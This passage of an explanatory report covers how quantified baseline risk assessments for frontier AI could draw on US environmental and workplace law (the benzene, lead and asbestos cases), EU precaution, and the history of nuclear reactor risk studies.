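# Measuring the risks of frontier AI before regulating it: quantified baseline risk assessments

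## What is a quantified baseline risk assessment?

A quantified baseline risk assessment is a numerical estimate of how likely and how severe a harm is before a new rule applies to its source. Lawmakers can use it to judge the size of the problem and, years later, whether the rule made a difference. Officials who deal with contaminated land have made such assessments for decades. For frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time), the practice is new and its methods are unsettled. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, observe that the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments from the Seoul AI summit all ask developers to assess large-scale risks but mostly don't specify how.

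### Hazard, risk and uncertainty

A hazard is a source of possible harm. Risk is the set of harms that could occur, each with its likelihood and severity. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gives the usual illustration: the ocean is a hazard, but crossing it in a rowboat is much riskier than crossing it on the liner Queen Elizabeth. Similarly, an AI model's ability to find flaws in software is a hazard, and how much risk it creates depends on who can use the model, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves.

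Kaplan and Garrick reduce risk analysis to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The analyst answers with a list. Each line holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure *x* of the damage, and the risk is the whole list:

*R* = {(*s*₁, *p*₁, *x*₁), (*s*₂, *p*₂, *x*₂), …, (*s*ₙ, *p*ₙ, *x*ₙ)}

Likelihood is the *p* column and severity is the *x* column. Removing the probabilities leaves what they define as the hazard. Jackson and colleagues find that most research on catastrophic AI risk is still roughly at that stage, with scenarios that have become sophisticated but few methods for assigning probabilities to them.

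No list of scenarios is ever complete, and critics of early reactor studies objected to them for that reason. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a last line for "other" scenarios and giving it a probability too, starting from the evidence that no such scenario has happened so far.

Many people define risk more briefly, as probability times consequence. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continually, defines it as the expected magnitude of harm over a set period, which is the same idea summed over all outcomes. Kaplan and Garrick thought "probability times consequence" was misleading and preferred "probability and consequence". Their objection is a good one, because an average is convenient for comparing options but leaves out most of the information in the list. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing $36 billion has an expected loss of $36 million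 a year, the same as a certain loss of $36 million every year. A government can budget for the certain loss, but it may not recover from losing $36 billion at once.

Uncertainty is different from risk. An heir who does not yet know whether an estate will come to $1 million or $2 million is uncertain, but she faces no loss and so no risk. In an assessment, uncertainty also includes doubt about the estimates. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases its reactor assessments on the same three questions, and its *Level 3 PRA Project* adds a fourth, which is how confident we are in the answers. An estimate of 5% that might really be 4% or 6% is very different from one that might really be 0.1% or 40%.

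Kaplan and Garrick argue that an event that has never occurred can still be given a probability, because a probability is a degree of belief, whereas a frequency is the result of repeated trials. They calibrate degrees of belief with a lottery. Giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. On this view, probabilities are needed precisely when data are scarce. A probability assigned this way has a clear meaning, but it may still be a poor estimate.

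A probability also needs a defined event and a defined period. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) contrasts the chance that one interaction with an AI system causes harm with the chance that at least one interaction does so during a year. Suppose one conversation in ten million ends in serious harm and people hold a billion conversations a year. The risk per conversation looks negligible, but about a hundred conversations a year would end in serious harm. A company and its critics could each quote an accurate figure and still appear to disagree.

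### The two baselines

"Baseline" has two meanings in this field.

The no-AI baseline is the level of a risk when attackers or other actors make little or no use of AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method developed at the non-profit SaferAI. The method first estimates what attackers achieve with "negligible or no use of AI" and then estimates what AI adds, which is called the uplift.

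The no-new-rule baseline is the level of a risk, with current or future AI, if legislators adopt no further regulation. It includes the effects of everything already in place, such as existing laws and companies' voluntary safeguards. This is the baseline lawmakers need to know what a bill would achieve.

The no-new-rule baseline has a precedent in American environmental law, where "baseline risk assessment" is an official term. The Congressional Research Service describes Superfund as a programme to ensure the cleanup of the country's most contaminated sites. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund (RAGS) Part A* defines the baseline assessment as an analysis of the current or future health effects of a site's hazardous substances "under an assumption of no action". Assessors collect data, estimate people's exposure, establish how toxic the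 substances are and combine these into a description of the risk. The EPA's regulation, *Remedial investigation/feasibility study and selection of remedy*, requires this step: the lead agency "shall conduct" a site-specific baseline assessment, and the results help determine the remedy. The results can also support doing nothing, as the guidance lists "no action" among the possible outcomes.

A contaminated site is an imperfect comparison for AI because it stays in place and technicians can sample its soil. AI's baseline risk without a new rule changes whenever a company releases a stronger model or a criminal group learns to use an old one, so estimating it partly means forecasting.

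### A worked example

The basic formula has three terms:

risk per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Murray and colleagues further break down the number of attempts into the number of attackers times the attempts each one makes, and the probability of success into a chain of steps, each with its own probability. A risk model is a chain of this sort that runs from hazard to harm, with a number or range at every step.

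Take an invented country in which criminals break into hospital computers and demand a ransom. All the figures are made up.

| | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-AI baseline | 200 | 5% | $1 million | $10 million |
| No-new-rule baseline | 300 | 8% | $1.5 million | $36 million |

The uplift is $26 million a year, and AI has multiplied the risk by 3.6. Three fairly modest changes produced this increase: attempts rose by a factor of 1.5, the success rate by 1.6 and the harm per success by 1.5. SaferAI's companion study of cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), calls more attacks "volume uplift", a better success rate "efficacy uplift", and an ability to go after larger or better defended victims "target uplift".

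Suppose that without a new rule attempts would climb to 400 next year, bringing the expected harm to $48 million. Parliament passes a rule, and the hospitals lose $40 million. The rule saved $8 million against the no-new-rule baseline, but it would look like a failure compared with this year's $36 million, and worse compared with the no-AI baseline of $10 million. Nobody will ever observe the $48 million, because the rule was passed. Anyone who estimates it afterwards will know the outcome and may have a stake in it, which is a practical reason to write the estimate down in advance.

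The single figures also don't show the uncertainty. If the true success rate with AI could be anywhere from 4% to 16%, the expected harm this year could be from $18 million to $72 million. When several inputs are uncertain, analysts use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each input from its plausible range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. Analysts can then use the spread of the results to estimate probabilities, such as a 10% chance that losses exceed $60 million.

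"Uplift" can mean the increase in risk, but most AI evaluators use it to mean the increase in a person's ability to cause harm. A large increase in ability may add little risk. For example, AI might greatly increase the ability of a million people to attack a hospital and add almost nothing to the risk if none of them wants to. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always show.

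Some companies instead judge a new model by its marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as the risk a model adds beyond that of existing models or other technologies. Small marginal risks can compound. If ten successive models each raise the existing risk by 10%, each looks nearly harmless on this measure, but together they multiply the risk by about 2.6.

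### Capability tests, safety cases and acceptable risk

A capability test measures what a model can do, such as how many practice hacking problems it solves. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, it measures a hazard. Frontier developers mostly manage risk with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger a duty or a safeguard. Murray and colleagues criticise these thresholds for tracking only the source of the risk and often missing attackers' behaviour and the path to harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. A test score can still serve as a key risk indicator, a measurable quantity from which analysts infer a value in a risk model. Inferring a value such as the 8% in the hospital example from a test score requires most of the judgement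 in an assessment.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. The developer typically writes it to defend that conclusion, whereas a baseline assessment should have no conclusion to defend. The two also differ in structure. Murray and colleagues explain that a safety case follows the logic of an argument, while a risk model follows the order of events from hazard to harm. They see safety cases and risk models as complementary, since a developer who argues that a system is safe enough to release can cite the risk model as evidence.

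Deciding what risk to accept is a separate task from estimating it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) treats risk assessment as one component of risk management, the wider and continuous process of finding and handling risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes risk analysis, which establishes likelihood and consequences, from risk evaluation, which determines whether the result is acceptable. Kaplan and Garrick go further and argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because people accept risks for the benefits that come with them. On their view, even a small risk is unacceptable if the same benefit is available more safely.

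Under Superfund, the EPA regulation generally treats exposure to substances that cause or may cause cancer as acceptable when it adds between one in ten thousand and one in a million to a person's lifetime risk of cancer. This is a risk threshold, a level of likelihood and severity above which an activity is not accepted. Soil samples can show whether a site exceeds the threshold, but officials had to choose the threshold. Similarly, $36 million a year in hospital losses is not an argument for or against a law until someone has estimated what the law would cost.

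### The forms an assessment takes

The broadest form is evidence synthesis, in which experts collect and weigh existing research. An example is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts guided or wrote. It makes no policy recommendations. A synthesis doesn't have to produce a number, so it may not qualify as quantified on its own.

A risk model produces numerical estimates. It borrows from probabilistic risk assessment, an engineering practice developed for reactors and aircraft that breaks a rare accident into steps and combines their estimated probabilities. This approach may not carry over to AI. Jackson and colleagues note that the classical version assumes engineers can identify most ways of failing in advance, which they can't do for a general-purpose system in an open-ended environment. Khlaaf objects in particular to methods taken from hardware safety,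 because these rely on measured rates of random breakdown, while software fails systematically, through faults in its design.

In an expert forecast, experts estimate probabilities directly. Expert elicitation is a structured way to get these estimates when data are missing. In the Delphi method, for example, a panel answers a series of questionnaires and works towards consensus.

An uplift study is an experiment in which some participants attempt a task with an AI model's help, others attempt it without, and researchers compare the results. Developers already refer to such studies in their safety policies, sometimes vaguely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one policy for setting its threshold at "material uplift", to be established through uplift studies, without specifying how much uplift is material.

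These forms are often used together. For example, a risk model might combine the change in one success rate, measured by an uplift study, with expert estimates for the steps that experiments cannot test.

People disagree about whether these assessments should come before regulation. Lawmakers may entrench rules that do not work if they act without evidence, but AI changes faster than researchers can study it, so waiting may leave the public exposed. The disagreement is harder to settle because some of the missing evidence may only come from regulation itself, through rules meant mainly to produce information about risk, such as mandatory testing or incident reporting.

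## When does the law require a quantified finding of risk before a rule?

Judges and legislators rarely require a numerical estimate of risk. But American courts often require an agency to find that a risk is serious enough to regulate before it makes a rule, and that finding can be hard to defend without a number. How much the agency must prove depends mainly on the wording of the statute it acts under. The leading cases concern benzene, lead in petrol and asbestos. Everyone accepted that all three could be deadly, but they disagreed about what else the regulator had to show.

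### Benzene and "significant risk"

Benzene is a solvent and an ingredient of petrol. In 1971 the US workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), limited it to 10 parts per million (ppm) of workplace air, a figure it took from an existing voluntary standard. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the US Supreme Court described in unusual detail what happened next.

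In 1977 government researchers reported seven leukaemia deaths among 748 workers at two Ohio factories, five times the expected number. They believed that benzene exposures there had generally stayed below 15 ppm, but a 1948 survey had measured well over 100 ppm at one of the plants. Based on the report, OSHA issued an emergency limit of 1 ppm, which a court blocked. OSHA issued a permanent 1 ppm limit in February 1978, after conceding that the study did not show harm at low doses.

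That left one study of workers exposed to less than 10 ppm, in which Dow Chemical found three leukaemia deaths among 594 employees, where 0.2 were expected. The researchers did not regard this as proof, partly because all three had probably worked with other suspect chemicals. OSHA didn't think it needed proof, because its policy for any carcinogen was to assume that no dose is safe unless someone demonstrates otherwise, and then to set the limit as low as industry could manage without ruin. Under that policy the size of the risk at 10 ppm didn't matter, and OSHA never asked for comments on it.

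An industry witness calculated that, even on the most cautious assumptions, current exposures would kill at most two people every six years in a workforce of about 30,000. OSHA rejected the calculation because it thought the data were too limited to relate dose to deaths. The agency expected the new limit to require $266 million in investment and about $200 million in first-year running costs, and its figures indicated that the limit would reduce benzene exposure for about 35,000 workers.

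The Court struck the limit down. Justice Stevens, who wrote the main opinion, started from the statute, which defined a standard as something "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". He reasoned that a workplace must be unsafe before a rule can be necessary to make it safe, and that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since driving a car and breathing city air carry some risk but are not usually considered unsafe. OSHA therefore first had to find that 10 ppm posed a significant risk that a change in practice could reduce. He also worried that OSHA's theory gave it too much power, because thousands of workplace substances are known or suspected carcinogens and the agency could have imposed enormous costs over any of them for little benefit.

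Stevens gave two examples of what "significant" might mean. A one-in-a-billion chance that a drink of chlorinated water will cause a fatal cancer is clearly not significant. If regularly inhaling petrol vapour has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well call the risk significant. Stevens left OSHA to draw the line within that million-fold gap and said the test was not a "mathematical straitjacket". OSHA has since treated a risk of one in a thousand over a working life as clearly significant. The industry's upper estimate comes to about one in 2,000 over a 45-year working life, so OSHA might have had a respectable case if it had accepted that estimate.

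OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 ppm posed a significant risk. That standard of proof applies to the finding that the risk is significant, and the risk itself can be as low as one in a thousand. OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability or come anywhere near scientific certainty. It could use the best available evidence and make assumptions that err towards protecting workers, if reputable scientists supported those assumptions. It could also order monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed to less than the limit, and tighten the limit later if the results justified it. The monitoring and testing requirements mainly produce evidence, and they needed less support than the limit itself.

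Stevens wrote for a plurality of four of the nine justices. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the case, two justices who voted with him differed in their reasoning. Justice Powell would also have required costs to bear a reasonable relation to benefits, and Justice Rehnquist thought Congress had given the Secretary of Labor too little guidance. A year later, in a case about cotton dust, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to add Powell's requirement and upheld limits OSHA had set without weighing costs against benefits.

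The significant-risk test survived and has had practical effects. A U.S. Department of Justice brief describes how the Secretary of Labor applied it to cottonseed mills. Medical experts agreed that the dust there was more than a nuisance, but the Secretary found too little evidence that lower limits would substantially reduce a significant risk. The experts recommended medical surveillance, partly to gather the missing evidence. In 1987, nine years after first setting the 1 ppm limit for benzene, OSHA adopted it again, this time with a quantified estimate of the leukaemia risk.

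### Lead and precaution

In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), four years before the benzene decision, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, was far more willing to accept uncertainty. By five votes to four, it upheld an EPA order requiring refiners to cut lead in stages, over five years, to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon of petrol. The EPA had acted under the Clean Air Act, which allowed it to restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare".

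The manufacturers argued that the EPA needed proof that harm had occurred or, failing that, was probable. Judge Skelly Wright answered that a hurricane can endanger a town even if it then misses. He wrote that danger combines probability and severity, so either a small chance of great harm or a large chance of lesser harm can justify a rule. Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk also combines probability and severity.

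Wright also explained why waiting for certainty would not work. People had breathed lead at then-current levels for 15 to 20 years at most, while the feared effects might take a lifetime to appear. Exposure was so widespread that researchers could not find an unexposed comparison group. People also absorbed lead from food, paint and dust, which made the share from cars hard to isolate. Researchers could not ethically run experiments that poisoned volunteers to get faster answers.

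One of the companies, Ethyl, argued that lead from petrol had to be dangerous "in and of itself" before regulators could act on it. The judges replied by describing a hypothetical person with 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood from the air and another 30 from food. Neither amount is dangerous alone, but together they are a definite threat. If regulators could act only on sources that were dangerous alone, they could not act on either one. Much the same objection applies to AI developers who judge each model only by its marginal risk.

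The judges said the EPA could not act on "hunches or wild guesses", and the agency had published three successive reviews of the health evidence, the last of which discussed studies on both sides. This makes *Ethyl* easier to reconcile with the benzene case than it first appears. Neither court required an exact probability, and the EPA had found a "significant risk of harm" and explained why, whereas OSHA had used a presumption instead of a finding. The standards of review also differed, since the EPA needed only a rational basis for its decision and OSHA needed "substantial evidence".

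### The Red Book

By the late 1970s, scientists, companies and public-interest groups were attacking the way agencies estimated the risks of saccharin, formaldehyde, asbestos and other substances. Some critics proposed moving this work from regulators to a separate scientific body, and the American Industrial Health Council, an industry group, promoted one version of the idea. Congress ordered a study of the question, which the National Research Council published in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, known as the Red Book.

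The committee that wrote it divided risk assessment into four steps, and the benzene dispute shows what each involves:

1. Hazard identification establishes whether a substance causes a given harm. Benzene causes leukaemia.
2. Dose-response assessment establishes how the probability of harm changes with exposure. OSHA said it could not do this for benzene at low doses.
3. Exposure assessment establishes how many people are exposed, and to how much. In one set of petrochemical industry figures, only 7 of 496 exposed employees breathed between 5 and 10 ppm.
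4. Risk characterisation combines the other steps into a description of the risk, including the uncertainty.

According to the first chapter of the National Academies' online edition, an agency may regulate after identifying a hazard, without completing the other three steps of a risk assessment, if policy or its statute allows. For example, the Delaney Clause, which Congress passed in 1958, barred food additives that cause cancer in people or animals without requiring an estimate of how many people would fall ill.

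On the main dispute, the committee advised agencies to keep risk assessment distinct from regulatory decisions but to do both within the same agency. Moving the assessors elsewhere would not give them better data, and it would make them slower to respond to regulators' needs. The committee recommended independent scientific review, written assessments that state their assumptions, and uniform "inference guidelines", which set out in advance how to fill gaps in the data, such as which mathematical model to use when studies cover only high doses. Such choices are partly policy, and settling them beforehand makes it harder to pick whichever one suits the desired rule. Someone assessing AI risk who converts a benchmark score into a criminal's chance of success must make the same kind of choice, usually without an agreed guideline.

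The EPA built the Red Book's principles into its own practice. But the committee that wrote the book thought the basic problem was sparse and uncertain knowledge, and it saw no ready solution. It did not expect even much better assessments to end the controversy over rules.

### What heavy duties of proof cost

A regulator can study a risk extensively and still lose in court, as the EPA did when it tried to ban asbestos. The agency announced its plans in 1979, had a panel review more than a hundred studies, and banned most asbestos products in 1989. It estimated that the ban would save 148 to 202 lives, depending on whether it discounted future lives, at a cost of roughly $450 million to $800 million. The Fifth Circuit threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

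At the time, the Toxic Substances Control Act required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would protect adequately against an unreasonable risk. The EPA had compared a baseline of no further regulation under the Act with its preferred rule, a ban on asbestos manufacturing. The judges also wanted the costs and benefits of milder options, such as warning labels or tighter workplace controls. They objected that the EPA had refused to compare the ban with a workplace using the best available controls, which made the ban's benefits look larger.

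The breakdown by product also weakened the EPA's case. The ban as a whole would have cost between $2 million and $5 million per life saved, but banning asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each. The EPA answered that more lives would be saved after 2000, but it had stopped counting at that year, so the court would not let it use those lives to justify almost any cost. The EPA had also declined to estimate the risks of substitutes, even though some were known carcinogens and critics had credible evidence that asbestos-free brakes could cause more road deaths.

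The point about substitutes was fair. Petrol with another additive, MTBE, which cut smog-forming emissions, had already begun to replace leaded petrol. By the end of the 1990s, as McGarity recounts in *MTBE*, MTBE had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater. A formal finding on substitutes might still have missed this, because the Clean Air Act required the EPA to consider a replacement's emissions before banning an additive, and the harm from MTBE came from leaks.

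According to the EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase Out*, the ruling left bans only on a few asbestos products, including flooring felt and certain papers, and on any new uses. The ruling had a larger effect on the regulation of other chemicals. The EPA stopped trying to use its power to ban them, and Rothschild (2024) describes the Act as long considered a dead letter as a result. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016, and in 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos still imported into the country. The EPA's own analysis was partly to blame for the decades of delay. The judges said they would have been tempted to uphold the ban on brakes, which accounted for most of the benefits, if the only dispute had been over the EPA's figures for lives and costs.

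The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 58 significant OSHA workplace standards in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012). The standards took an average of 93 months, or nearly eight years, to finish, with a range of 15 months to 19 years. The average rose from 70 months for standards finished in the 1980s to 118 months for those finished in the 1990s. OSHA had issued no emergency standard since 1983 because it found the necessary evidence hard to compile. GAO's Revae Moran testified that a quarter of the standards took ten years or more, according to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*.

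The benzene decision does not account for all of this delay. Experts and officials also blamed extra procedures and shifting priorities, and Moran said that in some cases GAO could not tell what had taken so long. GAO's figures start in 1981, after the decision, so they cannot be used to compare how long standards took before and after it. The most useful figure for a legislator may be that the nine standards with timetables set by statute or court order took 55 months on average, about half as long as the rest. Congress had exempted OSHA from some of the usual procedures for at least three of those nine.

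### Europe's precautionary principle and impact assessments

The European Union's precautionary principle explicitly allows officials to act before a risk assessment is complete. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) describes the problem as balancing the freedom of people and firms against the need to reduce harm. Under the Commission's guidelines, as *IFT Daily News* (2000) reported them, the principle applies only when both the scientific evidence is insufficient, inconclusive or uncertain and a preliminary evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern that the effects may be inconsistent with the EU's chosen level of protection. Authorities may then stop the distribution of a product or withdraw it from the market, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*.

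The precautionary principle requires less than the benzene test, because regulators don't have to show that a significant risk is more likely than not. But the European Commission still wants precautionary measures to be proportionate, consistent with earlier ones, and based partly on the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. Officials should review the measures as new data arrive. They can also make someone, such as the producer, responsible for supplying the evidence needed for a full assessment, so a precautionary measure can help produce a quantified estimate of risk as well as substitute for one.

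Before the Commission proposes a law likely to have significant effects, it normally carries out a separate impact assessment. It compares several options with a baseline of unchanged policy, as it did for the AI Act, quantifying what it can and describing the rest. The European Parliament and the Council, which pass the law, can still choose something else, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in *Afton Chemical* (2010), a dispute over limits on another metallic fuel additive.

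The American equivalent, Executive Order 12866 of 1993, requires agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their most significant rules, and the White House budget office reviews the results. Other laws require agencies to analyze the paperwork a rule creates and its effects on small businesses. The executive order gives companies no right to sue over a poor analysis, so a company that wants a court to strike down a rule has to rely on the agency's statute or on general administrative law, as in the cases above.

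### Legislatures and agencies

Congress does not have to find a significant risk before it passes a law. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court held that ordinary economic legislation may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". The exceptions are mostly laws that restrict constitutional rights. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state could not show that the games caused harm. An AI law that restricts what a model may tell people could face similar demands for evidence. For most other AI rules, a legislature that waits for a quantified baseline is making a political choice, since the law seldom requires it to wait.

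An agency has much less freedom, and the legislature decides how much. In the Clean Air Act, Congress required an actual "adverse effect" before the EPA could list a general air pollutant, but only danger before it could restrict a fuel additive. The House of Representatives had wanted to require "specific findings" about fuel additives, but the final text left those words out, and Judge Wright relied on the omission in *Ethyl*. The drafters of an AI bill face the same choice. If they let an agency restrict models that pose a "significant risk", courts may apply the benzene test. If they also require the least burdensome measure, the agency may have to estimate the effects of every milder option first. Drafters can also shift the burden of proof to developers, as Congress has done for makers of some toxic substances, or write duties to test models and report incidents into the statute, which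 would apply without the agency first making a risk finding.

Vague statutory wording has also become riskier for regulators. The judges in *Ethyl* gave "great deference" to the EPA's reading of "will endanger", although they also thought it was correct. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. If Congress told an AI regulator to prevent "unreasonable" risk and said no more, the regulator might not learn how much it had to prove until a court reviewed its first rule.

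## What happened when numbers came before rules in other fields?

Officials have tried to quantify the risks of reactor meltdowns, laboratory-made pandemics, ozone loss and asteroid impacts before these harms happened, or before anyone had seen the worst of them. A law or policy followed in all four fields, but it is harder to tell whether the numbers led to it, because an accident or a discovery often came at about the same time.

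### Reactors and the worst case

In the 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Private insurers would not cover the full cost of a reactor accident, so Congress was considering a bill to have the government cover part of it. Senator Clinton Anderson asked the AEC how bad an accident could be, and it passed the question to Brookhaven National Laboratory. The AEC's resulting report, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (usually called WASH-740), came out in March 1957, nine months before the country's first large civilian power reactor started up.

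The researchers imagined a typical reactor about 30 miles from a major city, assumed that half of its radioactive fission products escaped, and calculated where the cloud would go in different weather. In the worst case, the accident would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage.

The researchers could say much less about probability, because reactors had not run long enough to provide useful statistics and nobody could assign dependable values to the separate failures that might combine into a disaster. They asked experts for estimates, but some refused to answer. The rest put the chance of a major release outside the containment building at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. The researchers warned that no real evidence supported these figures.

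President Eisenhower signed the Price-Anderson Act that September. WASH-740 came before the Act but was not its main cause. A committee had already approved a similar bill in 1956, before the study began, and a General Electric executive testified that his company would stop work on a power station near Chicago unless it was protected from liability. The Act's $500 million limit on government cover did not come from the study either, as the study's worst case would have cost 14 times as much. The AEC's chairman cited WASH-740 to argue for the bill, and Congressman Chet Holifield cited it to argue against the bill.

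The study became a lasting political problem. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how opponents of nuclear power adopted it and how an attempt to update it in the mid-1960s made things worse. Reactors had become larger, so the estimated damage was greater. One contractor, working from limited operating data, could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second estimate ranged from one in 100 million to one in ten quadrillion per reactor-year. The AEC's staff considered both estimates useless, and the agency didn't release the update until 1973, after a lawyer threatened to sue for it. By then the worst case had risen to perhaps 45,000 deaths.

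### Fault trees and event trees

By then the AEC had hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate probabilities as well as consequences. The work took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. Congress meanwhile abolished the AEC and gave its safety work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which published the study in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, or WASH-1400.

Rasmussen's team combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works back through the pumps, valves, power supplies and human errors that could cause it. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), and analysts estimate from a fault tree that emergency cooling fails once in 100 times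 it is needed. That path leads to a meltdown once in 100,000 reactor-years. The team repeated this for thousands of paths and added up the results. The method is useful because pumps and valves fail often enough to provide data, even if no reactor has ever melted down.

Multiplying failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent or the analyst accounts for how they depend on each other. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) gives the example of the Fukushima site, which had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year and they failed independently, the chance of losing exactly 12 would be about one in 100 billion. The 2011 tsunami disabled 12 at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

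WASH-1400 put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor-year, or one in 200 each year across the 100 reactors that the NRC expected by about 1980. It estimated that most meltdowns would kill nobody nearby. It put the chance that any of the 100 reactors would cause 1,000 or more early deaths at one in a million per year, the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many people. The analysts thought their probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

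The executive summary put the meteorite comparison in a chart, next to dam failures and air crashes. The chart showed only deaths soon after an accident, and the summary covered later cancers separately. Wellock traces these comparisons to James Ramey, an AEC commissioner who saw the study partly as public relations and said of it, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it."

However, some of the study's findings were unwelcome to its sponsors. Reactor officials had long thought of a meltdown as a one-in-a-million event, but the 1974 draft estimated the chance at one in 17,000, nearly 60 times as likely. The draft also found that small leaks, human error and common-cause failures contributed more to the risk than the few dramatic accidents regulators had concentrated on, such as the sudden rupture of a large pipe.

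### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

After heavy criticism of the study, the NRC appointed a review group in 1977 under Harold Lewis, a physicist. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and recommended using it more. They could not tell whether the study's estimate of the meltdown probability was too high or too low. The study had probably underestimated common-cause failures, which would make the estimate too low, but it had also ignored operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, which would make it too high. They were sure only that the error bounds were "greatly understated".

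They particularly criticized the executive summary, which most politicians and members of the public read instead of the full report. They thought it played down both the consequences of accidents and the uncertainty of the probabilities. They also found the full report so hard to follow that outsiders could not review it properly. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone could establish.

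In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figures reliable. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* told television viewers that some of the government's reassurance about nuclear safety had proved unfounded. One official recalled in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history with the same title as the study, that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff".

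Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water drained away, operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the core melted. WASH-1400 had identified this combination of a small loss of coolant and operator error as a major contributor to risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that neither the NRC's researchers nor its regulators had adjusted their priorities to reflect this. Official inquiries called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC was using it in licensing reviews and in choosing what to inspect.

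The accident therefore did more than the estimate to change regulation, though the estimate gave regulators a starting point. The NRC had rejected the study's overall number and neglected its ranking of dangers, which turned out to be the useful part. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, reports that American regulators do now use an overall number, a limit of one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years. It also reports that several dangerous industries adopted risk thresholds late, and often only after a prominent accident.

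### Predicted and observed meltdowns

Researchers have since compared the predictions with what happened. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that almost all statistical studies of past accidents have found that the industry's method dramatically underestimates the risk. Raju counted eight commercial reactors with core damage in 15,247 reactor-years worldwide by the end of 2012. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, used a stricter definition and counted five: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima.

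| Estimate | Reactors covered | Core damage per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| WASH-1400 (predicted) | US water-cooled reactors of the 1970s | 1 in 20,000 |
| NRC, from near misses | US, 1969–79 | about 1 in 430 |
| Wheatley and colleagues (five accidents) | World | about 1 in 3,000 |
| Raju (eight accidents) | World, to 2012 | about 1 in 1,900 |
| Areva (predicted) | EPR, a newer French design | about 1 in 1.4 million |
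| Westinghouse (predicted) | AP1000, a newer US design | about 1 in 2 million |

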